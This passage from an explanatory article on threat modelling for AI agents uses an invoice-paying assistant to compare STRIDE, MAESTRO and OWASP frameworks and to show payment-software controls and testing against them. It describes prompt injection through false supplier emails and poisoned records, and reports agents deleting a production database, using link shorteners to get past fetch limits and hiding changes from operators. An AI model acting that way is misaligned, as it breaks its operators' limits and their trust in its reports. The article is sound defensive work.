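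Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which he said would prevent such a deletion "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. A reliable rollback limits the damage if something else goes wrong, and a person should be able to start it without relying on the agent's advice.

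### Boundaries that would have held

Anthropic withheld details of the website cases to protect the organisations involved, so the boundaries suggested for them here are inferences from short descriptions.

| What the agent did | A boundary that software could enforce |
|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form | A web tool that reads pages but needs separate permission to submit anything |
| Got past a token or fee to reach data | Access only through credentials issued for the task |
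| Used link shorteners to avoid limits in the fetching tool | A check on every address the tool reaches, including after a redirect |
| Ran commands on an outside server | A list of approved sites and types of request |
| Attacked real systems during a test | A test network with no route to the internet |
| Deleted a production database | Credentials that work only on the development database |

These boundaries do not depend on the model recognising that it should stop. Better training can make workarounds rarer, as OpenAI's test of blocked commands showed, but boundaries are still necessary because an agent may not recognise a restriction or may be wrong about its surroundings.

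### Threats without an attacker

A threat model that lists only attackers leaves out all of these cases. A team using one starts by asking what an attacker can write to, which in the Replit deletion was nothing. The team might then conclude that a private database is safe because no outsider can put text in front of the agent.

Several defences against injection do not stop errors or unauthorised actions that arise without an attacker. A filter has no malicious text to find. CaMeL's tags mark values from the user's request as trusted, so they would not stop the assistant from choosing the wrong one of two trusted account numbers. A fixed plan prevents untrusted text from adding steps, but the planner can still write a bad step.

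OWASP's threat list includes cascading errors and misaligned behaviour, neither of which requires an attacker. Misaligned behaviour can go beyond taking shortcuts. Researchers at Anthropic describe cases in which a model pursued its own goal against the user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. An agent that hides its actions may also leave misleading notes, so the operator needs logs that the agent cannot edit.

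A designer can cover all these causes by starting from the harmful action instead of the person behind it. For example, the invoice assistant might pay the same invoice twice because of an injected instruction, a timeout, or two sub-agents that each pay without checking whether the other has. The rule about accounts on file would allow the second payment, but the payment software could prevent it by recording each supplier's invoice numbers and refusing any it has already paid. If the accountant wants no payments before Monday, the software should withdraw the assistant's permission to pay until then, because an instruction in the prompt would leave that permission in place.

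## Writing the threat model for one task in three designs

A designer who starts from the harmful action knows where each threat ends. Most teams use a published framework to find where a threat could begin and how it could lead to a payment. The frameworks sort threats differently, and each makes some threats easy to overlook.

### STRIDE and the path of an attack

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls STRIDE, a Microsoft method, the de facto baseline for threat modelling. STRIDE stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system as a diagram of outside parties, processes, data stores and the data flows between them, then considers which of the six could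 affect each element.

Checking each component of the invoice assistant this way would turn up forged senders at the mailbox, altered documents in the collection and missing records of who paid whom. But it can still miss a serious attack, as *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) shows with a workplace assistant. That assistant has authenticated access to a mailbox, filters what it retrieves, restricts who can use the model and calls only approved tools, so every component passes review. An attack like EchoLeak could still succeed because it uses each component as intended.

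The main problem is reviewing components one at a time. Schneider accepts that an analyst can find the attack with STRIDE by applying it to the whole path. An email that makes the assistant pay a stranger counts as elevation of privilege, but an analyst will see that only after following the email to the payment call. Schneider therefore traces outside text through the system before consulting lists of threats.

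### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE and five other established methods deal poorly with autonomous decisions, attacks on models and interactions between agents. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. In the invoice assistant, the layers would be roughly these:

1. **Foundation models:** the language model.
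2. **Data operations:** the shared collection and its search index.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the software that runs the loop.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers.
5. **Evaluation and observability:** tests, logs and monitoring.
6. **Security and compliance:** access rules and audits, which cut across the other layers.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the accountants, the payment system and any outside agents.

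The layers help an analyst who is thinking about emails remember parts they would otherwise forget, such as the logs. Someone who can alter the logs can hide a theft that began elsewhere. The layers are less helpful for ranking threats. Huang lists goal manipulation and tool misuse, the two threats that matter most for the invoice assistant, among 13 for the top layer, alongside fake marketplace reviews and manipulated prices.

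### OWASP's numbered threats

OWASP organises its guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, around what an agent can do. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists 17 numbered threats and includes a six-question decision path for finding the relevant ones.

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions |
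| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools or outside systems? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to do its job? | T10 overwhelming the human reviewer, T15 manipulating the user |
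| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 poisoned communication between agents, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

The guide leaves out most threats to retrieval. OWASP regards them as general problems of language models and refers readers to its Top 10 for LLM Applications, where entry LLM08 covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. An analyst who answers only the six questions could easily miss a false record in the shared collection, because the second question is about the agent's memory, and the collection belongs to the company. One example under tool misuse involves a poisoned vector database, but a reader would have to look for it.

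OWASP's newer Top 10 for Agentic Applications closes part of this gap. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, lists the ten risks as goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) explicitly includes poisoned document stores. The presentation's example of exploiting human trust (ASI09) is close to the invoice assistant. An assistant that has read a poisoned memory says a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

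A list of threats sorted by type of attack does not show a designer where to put each control, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out. T6, for instance, covers instructions in an email, in a tool's output and in the accountant's own request, and each needs a control in a different place.

### Government guidance

The joint guidance quoted earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), focuses more on how an organisation adopts agents. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. For threat modelling, the agencies refer readers to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but warn that existing lists may miss attacks unique to agents.

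They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding harm that arises from interactions between components, including people, when no single component is at fault. It suits honest mistakes better than a list of attacks does.

The most consequential advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the invoice assistant should prepare payments but not make them. A company that lets it make payments anyway should record who accepted the risk and why. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

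### Do frameworks find more flaws?

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond the Mandate*. They used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to produce STRIDE analyses, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. It generated 124 threat scenarios, none of which revealed a threat missing from the catalogue. The scenarios fully matched 19 of the 48 threats, partly matched 13 and missed 16. Two outside annotators judged all 16 missed threats to be genuine and distinct.

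MAESTRO's apparent clear win may be due as much to a difference in effort as to a difference in method. Researchers who had studied the protocol in depth wrote the catalogue, while STRIDE-GPT got one automated run per deployment. The pattern of misses is more informative. STRIDE-GPT missed only one of nine threats in which someone gains authority they should not have, but four of ten in which a validly signed payment differs from what the user meant. The invoice assistant is especially exposed to the second kind.

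Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods designed for AI systems to a small company's software, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They scored each method against the nine relevant categories in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. One method, based on STRIDE, covered three categories and missed prompt injection. The other two covered four each, including prompt injection. None identified supply chain weaknesses or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a system more freedom or permission than it needs.

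Seven members of the company's development team then read the results. One wrote that prompt injection was "a real eye-opener" and that the team on its own would not have caught data leakage through cloud services. That suggests the methods can help people who are new to these threats, although the team only rated a report and had not used the methods. Neither study compared a team using a framework with an equally careful team working without one, so it remains unproven that frameworks find more flaws. The frameworks have different gaps, which is a good reason to check a finished threat model against at least two.

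### The invoice assistant in three designs

The accountant's request, the mailbox, the collection and the people are the same in each design. The harmful actions to prevent are paying an account the supplier does not own, paying the wrong amount, paying twice, and revealing private records.

OWASP's questions do not distinguish a step-by-step agent from a fixed-plan one. Both decide their own steps, use tools and rely on authentication, so both get the same list of threats, even though an email can add an action to the step-by-step agent but not to the fixed-plan one. An orchestrator with sub-agents also gets threats T12, T13 and T14, which makes it look more dangerous whether or not it divides up permissions sensibly. The questions help the analyst decide which threats to consider, but the analyst still has to work out what an attacker can reach in a particular design.

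All three designs benefit from the same controls in the payment software:

- The agent's payment call contains only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The software finds the account number in a record that only the accounts department can edit, and a second person approves every change to that record.
- The software writes the payment reference itself, so an agent cannot put private data there.
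- It refuses any invoice number that it has already paid for that supplier.
- It compares each amount with the purchase order, enforces a weekly limit, and holds exceptions for an accountant.
- It keeps a log that no agent can edit.

These controls follow Meta's Rule of Two by leaving the release of payments to separate software. The table shows each design without these controls, the further controls it needs, and the risk that remains with all controls in place.

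| | Step-by-step agent | Fixed-plan agent with retrieval | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Components** | One model that reads everything and calls every tool | A planner that reads only the request, software that runs the plan, a model without tools that reads the mail, and a document search | An orchestrator and three sub-agents for mail, records and payments |
| **Trust boundaries** | Email to prompt; collection to prompt; model to payment system | Request to planner; email to the reading model; collection to the plan's values; plan to payment system | Email to mail sub-agent; collection to records sub-agent; every report and instruction between agents; payment sub-agent to payment system |
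| **Who can write what** | Anyone can write to the mailbox, and staff in several departments to the collection. Both reach the model that pays. | The same people can write to the same places, but their text reaches only the reading model and the plan's values. | The same people can write to the same places, and sub-agents may repeat their text to the orchestrator. |
| **Worst action without controls** | Pays any account, repeatedly, with private data in the payment reference | Pays a false account found in the collection, including for fake invoices | Pays any account on an instruction that began in an email |
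| **OWASP threats** | T2, T6, T7, T8; LLM08 for the collection | T2, T7, T8; T6 only through the accountant's request; LLM08 for the collection | T2, T3, T5, T6, T7, T8, T12, T13, T14; LLM08 for the collection |
| **Further controls** | A fresh prompt for each invoice; no unnecessary tools; no bank details in memory | Fixed formats for everything the reading model returns; a CaMeL-style policy on values | Fixed formats or multi-CaMeL's separate channels for handovers; payment permission for one sub-agent only; approvals stored outside the conversation |
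| **Remaining risk** | Wrong amounts within the limits; injected text that delays payments | Wrong amounts within the limits; unusual invoices that the plan cannot handle | Wrong amounts within the limits; checks that each agent leaves to another |

T10 and T15 apply to every design in which a person approves payments. T1 applies to any version that keeps a memory between sessions.

With the shared controls in place, the worst payment is much the same in all three designs: a wrong amount, within the limit, to a genuine supplier. The design still matters if the company gives the assistant a tool whose harmful uses are hard to describe in rules. For example, if the assistant could reply to suppliers, an email might cause the step-by-step agent to send out private records. The fixed-plan agent could not send a reply unless the accountant's request called for one.

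### A supplier email with false bank details

Suppose a thief sends an invoice that uses a real supplier's name and matches a genuine purchase order, with a note saying the supplier has changed banks. The note contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch it.

The step-by-step agent reads the note, then looks up the supplier in the collection and finds a different account number. It must choose between them, and the note contains a good reason to prefer the newer one. If it chooses wrongly, the money goes to the thief unless the shared controls are in place. With those controls, the payment call has no field for an account number, and the money goes to the supplier's real account. The agent could still try to get the supplier's record changed, so it must not have permission to edit that record.

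The fixed-plan agent takes the account number from the lookup, not the email. The reading model returns only the supplier number, invoice number and amount, so it doesn't pass on the thief's account number. But a colleague in another department might believe the same email and update the shared collection with the thief's number. The agent would then pay the thief while following its plan exactly, unless the payment software uses the accounts department's record.

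The orchestrator never sees the email. Its mail sub-agent reports that the supplier has new bank details, and its records sub-agent reports the old ones. The orchestrator may treat the difference as an ordinary update and tell the payment sub-agent to use the new account number. The payment sub-agent then receives the false number in an instruction from a trusted source. A handover limited to a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount would not include the false account number.

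In each design, the controls shift the attack to the people who maintain the supplier record. OWASP describes this kind of attack under T15, where an injection makes an assistant show a user the attacker's bank details in place of a vendor's, and the user makes the transfer. If the invoice assistant reports that a supplier's new details are "verified", an accountant may enter them. The assistant's report should never replace a phone call to the supplier's known contact.

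### An honest mistake

Now suppose a genuine supplier sends an invoice for $1,200 with a statement showing an account total of $8,400, which includes invoices the company has already paid. The model takes $8,400 as the amount due.

No design reliably prevents this. The step-by-step agent still has the email in its prompt and might notice the error, but nothing requires it to check the amount. In the fixed-plan agent, $8,400 is a valid amount in the right format, and no later step reads the email. In the orchestrator system, the mail sub-agent reports $8,400, and the other agents have nothing to indicate that the figure is wrong.

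The rules on account numbers and duplicates do not help either, because the account is correct and the invoice number is new. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order catches the mistake if the order exists and the permitted difference is small. If the payment goes out, the company can ask a known supplier for a refund, which is much easier than recovering money from a thief.

OWASP's list of threats has no obvious place for this mistake. T5 covers false information that spreads through a system, but OWASP presents it as an attack. The definition of T7 includes behaviour without malicious input, but the T7 example in OWASP's sample threat model for expense claims has an attacker exploiting processing deadlines. An analyst using the list should add a row for errors that involve no attacker.

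### A worked estimate

We can see which part of a design to improve by again multiplying the probabilities that the agent meets an injected instruction, follows it and is permitted to act on it. The inputs below are illustrative and describe one false email with no controls in place.

| Design | Meets | Follows | Permitted | Theft through the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.9% |
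| Fixed-plan | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Orchestrator with a weaker mail reader | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1 | 3.8% |

The fixed-plan agent gets a zero because its plan never takes an account number from an email. The same email could also mislead a person. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone who can edit the shared collection sees it, a 2% chance that they then change the bank details, and nothing to stop the change:

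$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 1\%$$

This route is open in every design. If the two routes are independent, the total risk is about 2.9% for the step-by-step agent, 1% for the fixed-plan agent and 4.8% for the orchestrator. With the shared controls, an email can no longer cause the assistant to send money to a new account. If the second person who approves changes to the supplier record misses one false change in ten, the risk from the other route falls to 0.1%, which is then the total for all three designs.

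A better model would reduce the risk less. If the step-by-step agent followed a tenth as many false emails, its total risk without the controls would fall only from 2.9% to about 1.2%, because the route through the collection would be unaffected. Real inputs would differ, but the company can repeat the calculation with its own test results to see which factor matters most.

### What approval costs

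Human approval can catch some of what the rules miss, but people approve many requests they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who judged each action as it came up approved 40% (96 of 238) of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. If accountants approved the same share and approval were the only control, the step-by-step agent's 1.9% would fall only to about 0.8%. Accountants checking payments may well do better, but a company should measure this before relying on it.

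In the experiment's initial sample of 94 people, policies that participants wrote themselves in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. The payment rules above are different because specialists can write and test them once for a narrow task.

Frequent requests also wear people down, an effect called approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. An attacker can cause fatigue deliberately. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an injection generates thousands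 of minor requests so that reviewers approve a large fraud without checking it properly.

If the company receives 200 invoices a week and each takes two minutes to approve, accountants spend almost seven hours a week on approvals. If the rules hold only one invoice in 20 for review, accountants could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why approval works best as a check on exceptions.

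What the screen shows matters as much as how often it appears. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. A payment of $1,200 to a familiar supplier looks harmless unless the accountant knows that the account number changed yesterday. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for at most $50 but authorises up to $80 with no restriction on who receives the money, because the screen presents the higher limit and the missing restriction as routine room for checkout costs. Aviv and colleagues recommend showing the exact maximum and stating plainly when there is no payee restriction.

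When an invoice is held, the accountant should therefore see a screen showing the amount, the purchase order, the original invoice, the account holder and the date the account was last changed. The payment software should produce this screen from its own records and execute only the payment shown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and removing targets that reward speed.

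### Testing the finished model

The payment software should be tested without the language model. A tester can act as an attacker who has already taken over the agent and send payment calls with an unknown supplier, a repeated invoice number and an amount over the limit. The rules against these calls are exact, so accepting even one is a bug. Schneider recommends challenging every control by asking what happens if someone bypasses it, misconfigures it or studies it before attacking.

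Tests of the whole system should follow the boundaries in the table. The tester puts a false email in the mailbox, a false record in the collection and, for the orchestrator, a misleading report in a handover. For each run, the tester should record separately whether the agent read the false text, followed it and received permission to act. The tests should also include problems that no attacker caused, such as the misleading statement total, and enough ordinary invoices to show whether the controls block legitimate work. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent runs, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, though an attacker who adapts could succeed more often.

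For *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) attacked NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant in a sandbox, with and without defences, and released records of 10,796 complete runs. Each record includes the intermediate tool calls and the final answer, so a tester can see how far an attack got before something stopped it. Testing the invoice assistant also requires a sandboxed copy of its environment, with a payment system that moves no money.

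Attacks that unfold over several sessions need their own tests. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for such attacks. A tester could send a false email one week, delete it, and check whether it still affects the next week's payments.

The people who approve payments need testing too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and giving them deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they cause harm. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, the agent is in practice acting alone, even if company policy requires human approval.

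A passed test applies only to the version tested. The camera attack began with an update that changed only a sub-agent's prompt. The sub-agent then stopped reporting amounts above the user's limit. The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes a model, prompt, tool or permission, and it should review and version its prompts as carefully as its code.
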